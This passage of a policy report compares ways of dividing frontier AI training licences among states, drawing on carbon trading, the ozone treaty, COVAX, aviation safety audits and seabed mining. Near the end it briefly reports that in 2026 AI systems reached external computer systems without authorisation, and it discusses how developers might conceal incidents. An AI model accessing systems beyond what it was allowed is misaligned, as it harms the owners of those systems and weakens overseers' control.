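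Emissions and AI use can both be divided into small per-person shares, but a frontier training run cannot. *AI Cap-and-Trade* cites a figure of about 2.5 billion prompts a day for OpenAI, or roughly 110 a year for every person in the world. A regime could guarantee everyone a basic amount of use, or distribute licence fees per person, without dividing any training runs.

Caney's objection is stronger for AI than for carbon, because access, money or votes can make up for a missing licence. Shue's distinction also applies to rationing AI use, where it would put a clinic's diagnoses ahead of advertising. His unsellable minimum would stop a government from trading away its people's access. Counting future people would matter little, because the licence income in the earlier example was only about $2.40 per person a year.

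The defences of past use are weaker for AI than for carbon. A tight training budget leaves nothing as good for latecomers, so Locke's condition is violated from the start. Knight's point about costs has some force because companies have spent heavily on data centres. But the companies could use many of the same chips to run existing models, and chips go out of date much faster than suburbs do.

### Free allowances for efficient companies

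Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi borrow from carbon markets in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, published in January 2026. They aim to reduce AI's energy use and help smaller companies and academics compete. Their cap covers only the use of models, because they think limiting training would be unrealistic and damage research.

Each company gets free allowances equal to *O* × *B* × *C*. *O* is its output, measured in computing operations. *B* is the benchmark, the power an efficient company would need per operation. *C* is an assistance factor, normally 1, which regulators could raise for a company that uses clean energy or lower for one that broke the rules or abused a monopoly.

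Suppose two companies each run 100 units of computation and the benchmark is one unit of power per unit of computation. Both get 100 allowances. The first is efficient and needs only 80, so it can sell 20. The second needs 120 and has to buy 20. Companies can also save allowances for later years.

Bornstein and Bedi reject equal allowances for companies because their customer numbers differ so much. OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, would have to turn some away if it got the same amount as Harvey AI, a much smaller company. This is a good reason not to treat companies as equals, and it resembles the complaint that equal shares per state ignore population. But it protects only existing users, so a country whose people barely use AI would generate almost no allowances under the formula.

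The formula also does not fix the total number of allowances, because a company that runs more computation can qualify for more of them. The paper proves that companies would compute less under its scheme, since every operation uses up an allowance they could have sold. But the proof covers only a single year, with each company's allowance fixed. If this year's output raises next year's allowance, companies have a reason to compute more now, much as a future cut-off date would encourage states to buy chips.

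This scheme gives allowances away for free because companies might otherwise move to countries without such a scheme. A treaty that covered every country with large data centres would remove most of that risk. The regime could then auction the allowances and divide the proceeds equally among the world's people. An auction would still reward efficient companies.

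## Need: the ozone treaty and COVID-19 vaccines

Dividing a scarce good by population gives two people the same share even when one needs it far more than the other. Two international schemes tried to take need into account. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, let poorer countries keep using ozone-depleting chemicals for longer than rich ones. COVAX, a vaccine-sharing programme, bought COVID-19 vaccines that other countries had developed and supplied them to poorer ones. Negotiators of an AI treaty that promised to meet the needs of poor states would likewise have to choose between permitting those states to train models and giving them the use of models trained elsewhere.

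### A ten-year delay

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. They rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In the 1980s, rich countries used most of the world's CFCs, while many families in poorer countries did not yet own a refrigerator.

The ozone treaty's original terms for developing countries, in *Article 5* (published by the UN Environment Programme), applied to those that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person a year. A qualifying country could delay each cut by ten years "in order to meet its basic domestic needs", as long as it stayed within 0.3 kilograms.

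China had about 1.1 billion people and India about 800 million, so under that limit they could together have used some 570,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the world used in 1986. This gave both countries a strong bargaining position, because they could have cancelled out much of the benefit of other countries' cuts.

A country's later cuts were measured from its average CFC consumption in 1995 to 1997, or from 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower. Governments signed before those years, so a country stood to gain by using more CFCs during them, just as it would by buying chips before a future count. The Protocol at least limited how much a country could gain this way.

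The treaty used a crude test of need, based on a country's use of chemicals and its status as a developing country. That status has proved hard to lose. Qatar and Singapore still count as developing countries under the Protocol, although their people are richer than those of most countries that fund it. Later amendments made finer distinctions. For HFCs, refrigerants that warm the climate, UNEP's amended *Article 5* contains two timetables for developing countries and a possible exemption for very hot places.

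### The fund and the trade bans

In 1987 the parties to the ozone treaty promised to help developing countries get subsidies, loans and new technology, but they did not specify an amount or set up a fund. China and India did not join. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to end CFC use instead of halving it, and to create the Multilateral Fund.

The main argument was over whether the money would be new. According to a record of the preparatory talks published by UNEP, one delegation wanted it to come from the World Bank's existing resources. Brazil, China, Egypt and India were working out what compliance would cost them. The developing countries largely won. Under UNEP's *Article 10*, the money must be additional to other aid and cover "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory needed $2 million of new equipment anyway, and equipment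 for a CFC substitute cost $2.5 million, the fund would pay the $500,000 difference.

Rich countries contribute according to the scale the UN uses for its own budget. If the parties can't reach consensus on the fund, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others, so neither group can outvote the other. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund*, a study of how the fund learned to apply its rules, calls this arrangement "almost revolutionary" in relations between rich and poor countries.

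The amended treaty also gave developing countries a remedy if they received too little funding or technology to comply. A country that had taken all practicable steps could notify the other parties that it was unable to comply for this reason, and they could not start non-compliance procedures against it until they had met to consider its case. Non-nuclear states have no comparable remedy under the NPT, and their duties do not depend on whether the nuclear powers disarm.

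Countries that stayed out of the treaty lost trade. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members from 1990 and to stop exporting CFCs to them from 1993. Members also had to draw up a list of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those products from non-members unless they had objected to the list. A non-member could be exempted from these bans if members found that it was following the treaty's rules, so the treaty penalized harmful conduct more than refusal to sign.

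China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. By September 2009 every UN member had joined.

### What brought China and India in

The original 1987 treaty already contained the ten-year delay and most of the trade bans. China and India joined only after the fund existed, which suggests that the delay, a concession to need, was not enough for them, even with the threat of lost trade. The fund's first budget supports this reading. Governments set aside $160 million for three years and agreed to add up to $80 million if more countries joined, mainly with China and India in mind.

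The timing doesn't prove that payment alone persuaded countries to join, because the London meeting also gave them more to lose by staying out. The amended treaty banned all members from exporting CFCs to non-members. Rich countries had also agreed to give up CFCs altogether, so a factory that depended on the chemicals could expect to lose its best foreign customers.

A hypothetical example shows the three effects separately. Suppose switching to substitutes would cost a country $100 million now but $60 million after a ten-year delay, because substitutes get cheaper. Cutting its own use would bring $10 million in health benefits, and staying out of the treaty would cost it $30 million through trade bans. Even with the delay, the country would refuse to join, because the $60 million cost would exceed the $40 million in health benefits and avoided trade losses. It would join if the fund paid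 the $60 million. It would also join without any payment if the bans cost it $70 million.

Either the payment or the larger penalty can therefore bring the country in, but the payment also leaves it better off than it would have been without a treaty. If only the larger penalty is used, the country may be worse off and may have joined only under the kind of pressure that Valentini counts as coercion.

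Countries qualified for money from the ozone treaty's fund based on need, but the amount they received depended on the factories they had to convert. China, with its large chemical industry, therefore received far more than very poor countries that made few refrigerators. Small states still benefited from the bargaining power of China and India, because the same terms applied to every developing country that qualified. By about 2014 the fund had provided over $3 billion, according to a UNEP meeting report.

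The right to use CFCs was also temporary. People in poor countries needed cold food and safe medicines, and CFCs were only one way to get them. Once another gas could replace CFCs and someone else paid for the change, they had a much weaker claim to CFCs.

### Population first, need later

Vaccines raised the problem of need more directly, because people were dying while they waited. Three organisations led the COVAX vaccine programme: the World Health Organization (WHO), the vaccine alliance Gavi, and CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine research. Herlitz, Lederman and colleagues (2021) report in *Just allocation of COVID-19 vaccines* that 182 countries had joined by February 2021, and that the programme had by then secured about $2 billion for 92 poorer countries.

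In September 2020, WHO (2020) published a plan with two phases. In the first, each country would get enough doses for 3% of its people, which would cover front-line health workers in most places, and then further batches until it reached 20%. In the second, if vaccines were still very scarce, countries at greater risk would receive doses faster. WHO proposed to measure risk by how fast the virus was spreading, whether influenza was also circulating, how strong the health system was and how full the hospitals were.

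WHO treated population as a rough guide to need. It estimated that doses for 20% of the population would cover most of the people each country would want to vaccinate first: health workers, people over 65 and people with dangerous medical conditions. But the size of these groups varies widely between countries. In 2020 more than a quarter of people in Japan were over 65, compared with about one in fifty in Uganda. Doses for 20% of the population would have run out before Japan had vaccinated everyone over 65, while Uganda could have covered that age group and many younger adults.

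WHO had practical reasons for the rule. Nobody knew where the epidemic would be worst when vaccines arrived, and with a fixed percentage, governments and manufacturers knew what to expect. The rule also encouraged wealthy countries to join, since they would get doses at the same pace as everyone else. But WHO's own ethics advisers had recommended that the first priority be ending the pandemic and the second be protecting those at greatest risk of serious illness. They mentioned population shares only as one of several options.

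### Ranking countries by what a dose would do

Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020) proposed an alternative in *An ethical framework for global vaccine allocation*, published in *Science*. They object that equal concern for people does not require equal treatment of countries in different situations. Nobody would share out HIV drugs by population, they point out, when some countries have far more infections than others. Their Fair Priority Model sends each dose where it would prevent the most harm, in three phases:

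- The first phase aims to prevent early deaths. Its measure is the number of years of life that a dose would save, compared with a standard life expectancy that is the same for every country.
- The second adds economic harm. Priority goes to countries where a dose would do most to reduce poverty, avoid lost national income and save years of life.
- The third aims to stop the virus spreading, starting with the countries where it spreads fastest.

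The first measure counts the years of life that doses would save. Suppose 1,000 doses would prevent one death at age 75 in one country and an average of half a death at age 40 in another. If the standard table gives a 75-year-old 15 more years and a 40-year-old 48, the doses would save 15 years in the first country and 24 in the second. The second country gets priority, although the doses would prevent fewer deaths there. Using one table for everyone matters because a table based on local life expectancy would count a death in a poor country as a smaller loss than a death at the same age in a rich one.

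*Combatting Covid-19* criticises this preference for younger lives as "unethically selective". The income measure in the second phase is also questionable because it counts absolute losses, so reopening a business district in Zurich could count for more than reopening one in Lilongwe. The poverty measure favours poorer places, but whoever applies the model decides how much weight each measure gets.

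A ranking by need might also reward governments that had let the virus spread. Emanuel and colleagues reply that doses should go where they prevent future harm, and that people at risk often had little say in what their government did. They doubt that governments would exaggerate their outbreaks, because doing so would frighten visitors and investors. They would refuse doses to a country that could not use them, but recommend helping it build clinics and cold storage.

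The model is a better account of need than WHO's first phase, but population shares are easier to calculate and agree on. This mattered a lot in 2020, when negotiators had only months. The choice between the two rules still mattered less than who controlled the vaccines.

### What COVAX delivered

COVAX aimed to deliver at least two billion doses by the end of 2021. It delivered its billionth in mid-January 2022 and had reached nearly two billion when it closed at the end of 2023. Only about a tenth of the more than nine billion doses people had received worldwide by the end of 2021 came through COVAX, and fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had had a dose by then. *Voluntariness or legal obligation?*, an ethical comparison of COVAX with compulsory patent licences, notes that the poorest countries could not even protect all their health workers while rich countries were offering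 vaccines to everyone.

COVAX could apply its rule only to doses it had bought. Wealthy governments had signed contracts with manufacturers before COVAX had much money, which put them ahead in the queue. In March 2021 India, facing a surge in infections, held back exports from the Serum Institute, which COVAX was counting on for much of its early supply. The institute's deliveries to COVAX resumed only in November. A 2020 Pulitzer Center article had reported a warning that export controls might deny COVAX its doses.

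COVAX's allocation rule made matters somewhat worse. Gavi's *COVAX explained* describes how self-financing countries would get doses for a share of their population that depended on how much they bought, while poorer countries would get doses for up to 20% if donors provided the money. Rich countries could therefore sign their own contracts and still get doses from COVAX. In June 2021 Britain, which had already vaccinated most of its adults, received over 500,000 doses from COVAX, more than all of Africa received from it that month.

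Under the Fair Priority Model, those doses would have gone elsewhere, but the model could not have prevented India's export ban. Emanuel and colleagues proposed a limit on what countries could keep, but no authority had the power to enforce it. Under their proposal, a government could favour its own citizens until it had enough vaccine to keep each infected person from infecting more than one other on average. After that, it should release doses to places where they would do much more good.

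### A share of production

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025 (WHO, 2025), is meant to secure doses earlier. Under its plan for access and benefit sharing, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to provide WHO with 20% of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation and the rest at affordable prices (Lowy Institute, *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement*). Contracts would make the manufacturers' commitments binding.

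WHO would receive its share as doses left the factory, so rich buyers could no longer push it to the back of the queue. But the promise covers only manufacturers that take part, and a government could still block exports. The United States, home to several large vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026.

Governments cannot sign the agreement until they finish the annex that would put this plan into effect. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The annex was not ready for the Assembly of May 2026, and talks in July ended without consensus. One dispute concerns who can download genetic sequences. The Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want to allow anonymous downloads. Without knowing which company used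 a sequence, nobody can hold that company to a promise to share the vaccine.

In September, negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the system would cover and which laboratories and databases would take part (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In November, they reaffirmed that they aim to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

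Developing countries also wanted the means to make vaccines themselves. Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) reports that technology transfer was the last point settled in the main agreement, with some countries insisting that it be purely voluntary. The final wording leaves governments wide discretion. Manufacturers and their home governments were more willing to promise some of their products than to help others make them.

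### What would a poor state need from an AI treaty?

The need formula in the earlier example gave each state a share of the training budget according to its population and poverty. The Fair Priority Model instead measures need by how much a vaccine dose would reduce death or poverty. The two measures give very different results for training runs. Under the formula, a poor country with no chips or engineers could qualify for a large share that would do nothing to reduce its poverty. Measuring need by results therefore gives most poor states a much stronger claim to use AI than to train it.

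Poorer countries would also get access to existing models sooner than they could build their own. During the pandemic, WHO helped to set up a centre in Cape Town to develop mRNA vaccines for poorer countries. Its scientists had copied Moderna's vaccine in the laboratory by early 2022, but the centre did not produce vaccines for general use in time for the emergency. A new national AI laboratory would probably also take years to catch up, because its competitors would keep advancing. The government might do more good by spending the same money on electricity, internet connections and training for the people who would use existing models.

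The case for development rests on the experience of countries that depended on foreign vaccine factories. Governments with factories served their own people first, even when they had supported fair distribution in principle. The 2026 suspension of foreigners' access to American models shows that countries relying on foreign AI face the same danger.

*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) raises the related worry that sharing may deepen dependence. Wiaterek and Snoeij point out that developing countries have often supplied genetic material for research without getting the resulting medicines. They suggest that India could use its large market to demand both access to frontier systems and the means to develop them at home. Most poor countries have much smaller markets, so they would need to negotiate jointly or rely on a treaty rule that extended India's terms to them,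 as the Montreal Protocol's category for developing countries did.

A licence alone would not remove the danger. Compulsory licences let a country make a medicine without the patent holder's consent, but they do not supply a factory or people who know how to run it. Similarly, a state with permission to train AI would need chips, which the producing countries could refuse to sell, so it might come to depend on foreign hardware instead of a foreign model.

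Computing power would give a poor state more independence than access to a foreign service. With its own data centre, the state could run a copy of a finished model and adapt it to local languages. If the treaty required a version that worked without outside approval, the supplier could not switch that copy off from abroad. The copy and the chips would become outdated, but the country would have months or years to find another supplier. The supplier would face a greater risk of theft or misuse, so the regime might offer the most dangerous models only as a supervised service.

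Money is the most flexible kind of help, since a government could spend it on clinics instead of AI if clinics were the greater need. But money is less useful in a shortage, as COVAX found when doses went to buyers with earlier contracts. A poor state would therefore do better with a guaranteed share of supply as well as cash. The regime could require each licence holder to reserve a fixed percentage of the computing power it uses to run its models, measured month by month, similar to how the Pandemic Agreement would reserve vaccines as they are made.

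That guarantee would need a penalty for breaking it. The ozone treaty protected developing countries from sanctions if the promised money didn't arrive, and the possibility that China and India would keep using CFCs gave rich countries a reason to pay. Releasing Chad from a promise not to train frontier AI would not worry other countries, because Chad couldn't train it anyway. The regime could impose a stronger penalty by cutting the next year's licences of any holder that stopped supplying others. The United States might ignore such a penalty, and the case for a laboratory shared by several poorer states depends largely on how likely that is.

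## Safety competence: aviation audits and certification of AI jurisdictions

Under the four rules discussed so far, a country could qualify for a share without showing that it could use that share safely. In international aviation, by contrast, however large, poor or technically advanced a country is, others can refuse to admit its airlines if it supervises them badly.

### Whose certificate counts

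Governments signed the Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of international aviation, in December 1944. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 members, which publishes the treaty as the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000). Under Article 33, each country must accept the certificates and licences that another country issues for its aircraft and crews. Without this rule, an airline flying to forty countries might need forty sets of approvals. *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*, South Africa's paper for ICAO's Assembly, quotes the condition that the requirements behind a certificate must be "equal or above the minimum standards" set under the Convention.

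A safety certificate is only as reliable as the officials who issue it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) began auditing governments in 1999, after accidents had risen in the late 1980s and 1990s. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, auditors worked from a list of 790 questions between 2022 and 2024. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. Questions about designing and building aircraft don't apply to a country without that industry, so a small state can in principle score as high as France.

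Each question belongs to one of eight "critical elements" of supervision. The table gives ICAO's average scores for 2024, as percentages.

| Element | World | Western and Central Africa | Europe and North Atlantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An aviation law that gives inspectors access | 78 | 83 | 85 |
| 2. Detailed operating regulations | 75 | 78 | 77 |
| 3. An authority with clear functions, staff and money | 73 | 71 | 78 |
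| 4. Qualified technical staff | 63 | 61 | 67 |
| 5. Technical guidance, tools and safety information | 72 | 66 | 77 |
| 6. Checks before issuing a licence or certificate | 74 | 58 | 83 |
| 7. Continuing surveillance of licence holders | 63 | 48 | 77 |
| 8. Resolution of safety problems | 57 | 36 | 70 |

Western and Central Africa scores almost as high as Europe for its aviation laws, but only about half as high for resolving safety problems. A government can copy a good law fairly quickly, but it needs experienced inspectors to find faults and make airlines fix them. ICAO reports that 45% of states do not ensure that their authorities can attract and keep enough qualified staff, partly because the industry pays better. It also reports that 35% have no effective way to fund their safety authorities properly.

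The overall score would be a poor pass mark because every question counts equally. A country could score 90% and still fail the questions that matter most for safety, so ICAO calculates a separate score for priority questions. Results also go out of date, and in ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), the official who runs the audits sees a need to explore time limits on old results, though ICAO has made no formal decision.

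### What failing costs

ICAO publishes its findings but does not ban airlines; governments with large markets do. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses countries whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so, or sell seats jointly with American airlines. The FAA tests these countries against ICAO's minimum standards instead of American regulations (AviTrader, 2023).

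The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* describes two ratings. Category 1 means a country meets the standards. Category 2 means it has at least one of five deficiencies: missing laws, an authority without the expertise or resources for the job, poorly trained staff, inadequate guidance for inspectors, or weak records and surveillance. Airlines from a Category 2 country may continue any flights to the United States they had at the time of the assessment, under closer supervision, but they can start new services only with aircraft and crews leased from an approved airline.

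This treatment favours incumbents. If two countries have equally bad regulators, the one whose airlines already fly to New York keeps its flights and the other gets none. The safety rule grandfathers existing flights, and leading AI states might ask for the same concession if their own developers failed a test.

Rich and technically advanced countries can fail too. Israel, which manufactures aircraft, was in Category 2 from 2008 to 2012, and its airlines could not open new American routes during that time, according to International Airport Review's *FAA upgrades Israel's aviation safety rating to Category 1*. Mexico was in Category 2 from 2021 until September 2023. In April 2025, the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed Bangladesh in Category 2, along with an authority shared by six small Caribbean states. Sharing a regulator saves these states money,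 but a failing rating then applies to all six.

The European Union has kept its own list of banned airlines since 2006. The Local's *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why* (2026) puts the number at 154 as of June 2026. Of these, 126 come from 16 countries whose authorities the EU considers unable to supervise them. According to Passport News, these countries include Afghanistan, Angola, Armenia, Libya and Nepal. The listed airlines can't even fly over the EU. To warn travellers, the list also includes airlines that never fly to Europe, so it can hurt an airline's business elsewhere. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) describes a survey in which only 8% of Europeans said they would go ahead with booking a flight on a listed airline.

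A ban on all airlines from a badly supervised country also penalizes the well-run ones. The EU banned every Kyrgyz airline for 20 years, until June 2026. ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026) reports that the Kyrgyz authority had recently suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, in its effort to end the ban. A collective ban gives airlines a reason to demand better supervision, but a single careful airline can do little to end it. An AI developer could move abroad more easily than an airline, which would leave its home country with even less expertise.

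### What assistance has achieved

Between 2014 and 2024, the world average score in ICAO's audits rose from 62.5% to 68.7%, and by 2024, 86 states scored at least 75% (ICAO, 2025). When ICAO compared successive audits of the same states, scores had risen in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fallen in 39, by an average of 15 points. Since countries can lose competence, a licence that depends on it should expire unless the holder passes another audit.

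Some gains have been large. Logistafrica's *Nigeria* reports that Nigeria's score rose from 70% in 2023 to 91% in April 2026. South Africa reached a preliminary 95% in the same month, which Deneys' *South Africa 8th globally civil aviation safety* ranks eighth in the world. Both countries are now well above the European average for 2024. Enforcement seems harder to improve than organisation. In Western and Central Africa, the average score for authorities' organisation, staffing and funding rose from 44% to 71% over the decade, while the score for resolving safety problems rose only from 29% to 36%.

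Foreign experts contributed to some of the improvements. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its staff, and France, Britain and Singapore hosted donated courses. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites this as a case in which help resolved a serious safety concern, but the EU's ban continued until 2026. The EU may have had good reasons, but the case shows that a country can satisfy one examiner and still be shut out by another, so an AI treaty would have to specify whose verdict counts.

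The effect of assistance is hard to separate from that of the threatened bans. The European Commission claims in its *EU Air Safety List* that countries under scrutiny tend to improve their supervision to keep their airlines off the list. That is plausible, though the Commission is judging its own policy. Fatal accidents have fallen since 1999 despite much more traffic, but aircraft technology improved over the same period, and ICAO itself treats the audits as one of several causes.

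### A proposal to certify states

Trager and colleagues borrow from aviation, shipping and the rules against money laundering in an early proposal for AI, published in September 2023. An International AI Organization would certify states, not companies or individual AI projects. The system would work as follows:

1. The organisation sets minimum safety standards together with national regulators and developers.
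2. A state that wants certification writes the standards into its law and shows that it can enforce them.
3. That state licenses large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and large data centres.
4. Certified states refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to export chips, models and other AI inputs to them.
5. In a stronger version, a state has to adopt these trade restrictions to get its own certificate.

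The proposal's example thresholds are 10²⁴ FLOP for training runs, which the leading models of 2023 had already passed, and 1,000 advanced chips for data centres. Before training a model, a company would tell its regulator what data, methods and hardware it planned to use. The third licence, for data centres, would forbid them from renting computing power to unlicensed companies. It would help regulators catch developers that never applied for the other two licences.

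The fifth step addresses a common weakness of treaties. A country that punishes a rule-breaker usually loses some trade, so each member prefers to leave the punishing to others. Under the stronger version, a member that kept trading with uncertified states would risk its own certificate. Trager and colleagues concede that if one of a few key markets left, other members might drop the restrictions too. Those markets would presumably include the United States and China. Software is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft, since a company can sell access to a model over the internet. Haydn Belfield's later chip agreement, like the export controls here, would rely on the supply of hardware, which governments can control more easily.

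Another gap is that the proposal covers only civilian AI, so a government could train a model for its army or intelligence service without a licence. Trager and colleagues argue that private companies lead the field and that military agreements take longer to negotiate. These are reasons to begin with civilian AI, but a model trained for an army could also escape or be stolen.

### Open to every state, at least in form

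Unlike nuclear-weapon status under the NPT, certification is not limited to a fixed set of states. A state without any AI companies could pass by adopting the right laws and hiring competent inspectors, and then invite a developer to train models there. If the organisation certified companies instead, a country's position would depend on which companies were based there, and it could lose that position when one left.

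Certifying states also gives the duty to supervise AI developers to the governments that can punish them. States that sponsor seabed mining companies have a similar duty. Since governments would apply the same test to every state, they could more easily defend their trade restrictions under WTO rules, which allow safety measures that don't discriminate arbitrarily.

The equality is incomplete in practice. Trager and colleagues expect countries such as the United States and China to inspect their own companies, while the organisation would offer to inspect companies in states that can't afford a regulator. These states would choose the service and save money, but their companies would then answer to international inspectors while the leading companies answered only to their own governments. The NPT's inspections are unequal in a similar way. Trager and colleagues justify their arrangement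 by the risk that inspectors inside a leading laboratory could leak its methods. The risk is real, but their arrangement would leave the most dangerous training with the least independent scrutiny.

The proposal also sets no limit on how much the certified states may train, so a treaty with a fixed budget would still need a second rule for dividing it among them.

### The case for rewarding competence

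Safety competence is the only one of the five principles that matches the usual reason for licensing AI. If governments restrict training because a careless developer could harm people everywhere, they should first ask whether an applicant is careful. A country's population and poverty have no bearing on that, and its stock of chips has little bearing.

The people who gain most from a safety test may be those who never hold a licence. A farmer in Chad gets nothing if her country is allotted a tenth of a training run, but she is safer if the countries that train frontier models have strict regulators. This helps answer the complaint that the test favours a few states, as long as it reduces the danger and she gets a share of the benefits.

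Nigeria's audits suggest that countries can also build safety competence. A rule based on safety competence encourages governments to train inspectors, whereas one based on existing capability encourages them to buy chips. The inspectors would be useful even if the country never received a licence.

None of this entitles a competent state to keep the profits, any more than an airline pilot's skill makes the plane hers.

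### Can a newcomer ever qualify?

The most serious objection is that the test could be circular. To get a frontier licence, a developer and its state would have to show that they can handle frontier training safely. The best evidence would be a record of safe frontier training, which only licence holders could build. The first holders would then keep their licences indefinitely, and a formally open rule would work much like the NPT's fixed list of nuclear-weapon states.

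Aviation mostly avoids this problem. A new regulator can gain experience with a few small aircraft, and ICAO leaves out audit questions about industries a country doesn't have. An AI regime could not leave out questions about frontier training, because the licence would permit that training.

One solution is to issue graduated licences. A state might first supervise training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP and move up to 10²⁶ after, say, two years without a serious breach. Critics can reply that new abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly in larger models, so a good record with small ones proves little. But this also applies to the leading developers, who have no experience with models larger than those they have already trained. The regime would therefore have to extrapolate from smaller models for everyone.

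Graduated schemes can be hard to maintain. The FAA once had a conditional rating between acceptable and unacceptable, but it merged the conditional and unacceptable ratings in 2000. Newcomers could also find that the frontier had moved by the time they reached the top level. They would have a better chance of catching up under a treaty that capped the size of training runs, because the top level would stay fixed.

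The regime could also test supervisors separately from developers. A Kenyan inspector could spend two years at a British regulator that oversees frontier training runs, then return home with that experience. Kenya could then show much of its competence as a supervisor before any company had trained a large model there. Leading states might refuse to admit foreign inspectors for fear of losing secrets, but their refusal would be a good reason to doubt that they meant the test to be open.

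### Who writes the test, and who can afford to pass it

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a few private organisations hold most of the expertise needed to write standards. A leading company could recommend an expensive security measure that would also exclude its competitors, and few outsiders could tell whether the measure was necessary. Two of the proposal's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, though the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its authors' employers. The proposal would also sometimes let a state recommend a standard without revealing the technical reasons for it, which might keep dangerous knowledge secret but would require a lot of trust from everyone else.

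Independent assessors would help if the regime paid them and the companies could not choose them. Involving countries that do badly in the test would also help. The group now reviewing ICAO's audits has members from the United States and Britain, as well as from Senegal, Kazakhstan and the Eastern Caribbean authority that the FAA had placed in Category 2. Even so, many qualified AI assessors would probably have worked for the leading companies or hope to work for them.

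People subject to a test may trust it less than the people it protects. In the EU's survey, 75% of Europeans trusted the EU to update its list of airlines based on safety, without political or economic influence, but passengers and airline staff in Nepal might have been less trusting.

A poor country that can't pay its inspectors is not to blame for its poverty, but an underfunded regulator is dangerous whatever the cause. The regime should therefore refuse the licence but help pay for the regulator, as the ozone treaty's fund paid for new factory equipment. If permission for a training run sold for $1 billion, as in the earlier example, a 1% levy on twenty runs a year would raise $200 million. That would give 100 poorer states $2 million each, perhaps enough for a small team of specialists.

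Most of those states have no frontier developers to inspect, so many would do better to pool the money in regional regulators. Regional bodies already supervise aviation for groups of small countries, and ICAO assesses some of these bodies for a fee. Each government remains responsible for safety, no matter how much of the work it delegates.

The slow progress on enforcement in Western and Central Africa suggests that, besides money, officials need experience and the political support to act against powerful companies. Political support could be lacking in rich countries too, since a government may hesitate to stop a company that it regards as essential to its economy or defence.

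### What could measure competence now?

The most obvious measure of safety competence, the absence of a catastrophe, provides very little evidence. Suppose developers completed twenty frontier runs a year for five years without one. If every run carried the same independent risk, certifiers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk was below about 3% per run, because at 3% the chance of 100 runs without a catastrophe is about 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the risk was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs, or 1,500 years at twenty a year, so certifiers would have to rely on indirect evidence.

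One existing source of safety grades is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. Independent experts grade companies on subjects such as risk assessment, safety plans and governance. In the December 2025 edition, the best of eight companies got a C+ overall, so a regime that required a B would have certified none of them. No company got more than a D for its preparations against existential risks.

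The index is useful for comparing what companies publish and promise. But the experts rely largely on public documents and the companies' own answers, and they can't enter a laboratory to check whether staff follow the written plan. They also grade companies, while certifying a state would require evidence that its government could detect a problem and stop the work. An auditor could ask how many of the regulator's staff can test a frontier model themselves, whether the regulator has ever refused or halted a training run, and how quickly it could do so.

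In 2026, leading developers disclosed that their AI systems had reached external computer systems without authorisation. These incidents show that developers can build a powerful system without being able to keep it under control, so a regime would be mistaken to treat existing capability as a substitute for safety competence.

Counting disclosed incidents would be a bad test of safety competence. A company that monitors its systems closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and penalizing it for each report would give it a reason to look less carefully. A developer that has disclosed nothing might be safer than its competitors, or it might be hiding incidents.

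Aviation relies on investigators who are supposed to be independent of the regulator and the courts, so that people can report mistakes and others can learn from them. Even in aviation, this independence is hard to achieve. ICAO finds that only 44% of states have an independent investigation authority, and only 38% have an effective process for investigating serious incidents, which include near misses. Accident investigation has the lowest average score of the eight areas ICAO audits, at 56%.

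An AI regime could require developers to report incidents promptly, and could withdraw the licences of those that concealed them. It could then judge both the developer and its government by how soon the regulator found out, whether it stopped the work, and whether outside investigators confirmed that the repair had worked. A government that learned about a break-in from the victim would do badly, however advanced its companies were.

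## A mixed rule: licences to mine the deep seabed

A safety test does not determine how to divide a limited number of licences among those who pass, or what everyone else should get. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea tried to settle all of this for deep seabed mining. It combined a test of ability with a head start for early investors, a reserve for developing countries and a promise to share the income.

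Deep seabed mining licences are the closest existing model for a frontier AI licence, because an international body authorises companies sponsored by states to do something expensive and difficult that could harm others. Nobody has yet mined commercially under these rules, so the evidence is about how states and companies have competed for the licences.

### The common heritage of mankind

Potato-sized nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie scattered over parts of the deep ocean floor. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, is a particularly dense field. S&P Global's *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters* (2026) puts its area at about 4.5 million square kilometres and reports that it holds an estimated 21 billion tonnes of nodules.

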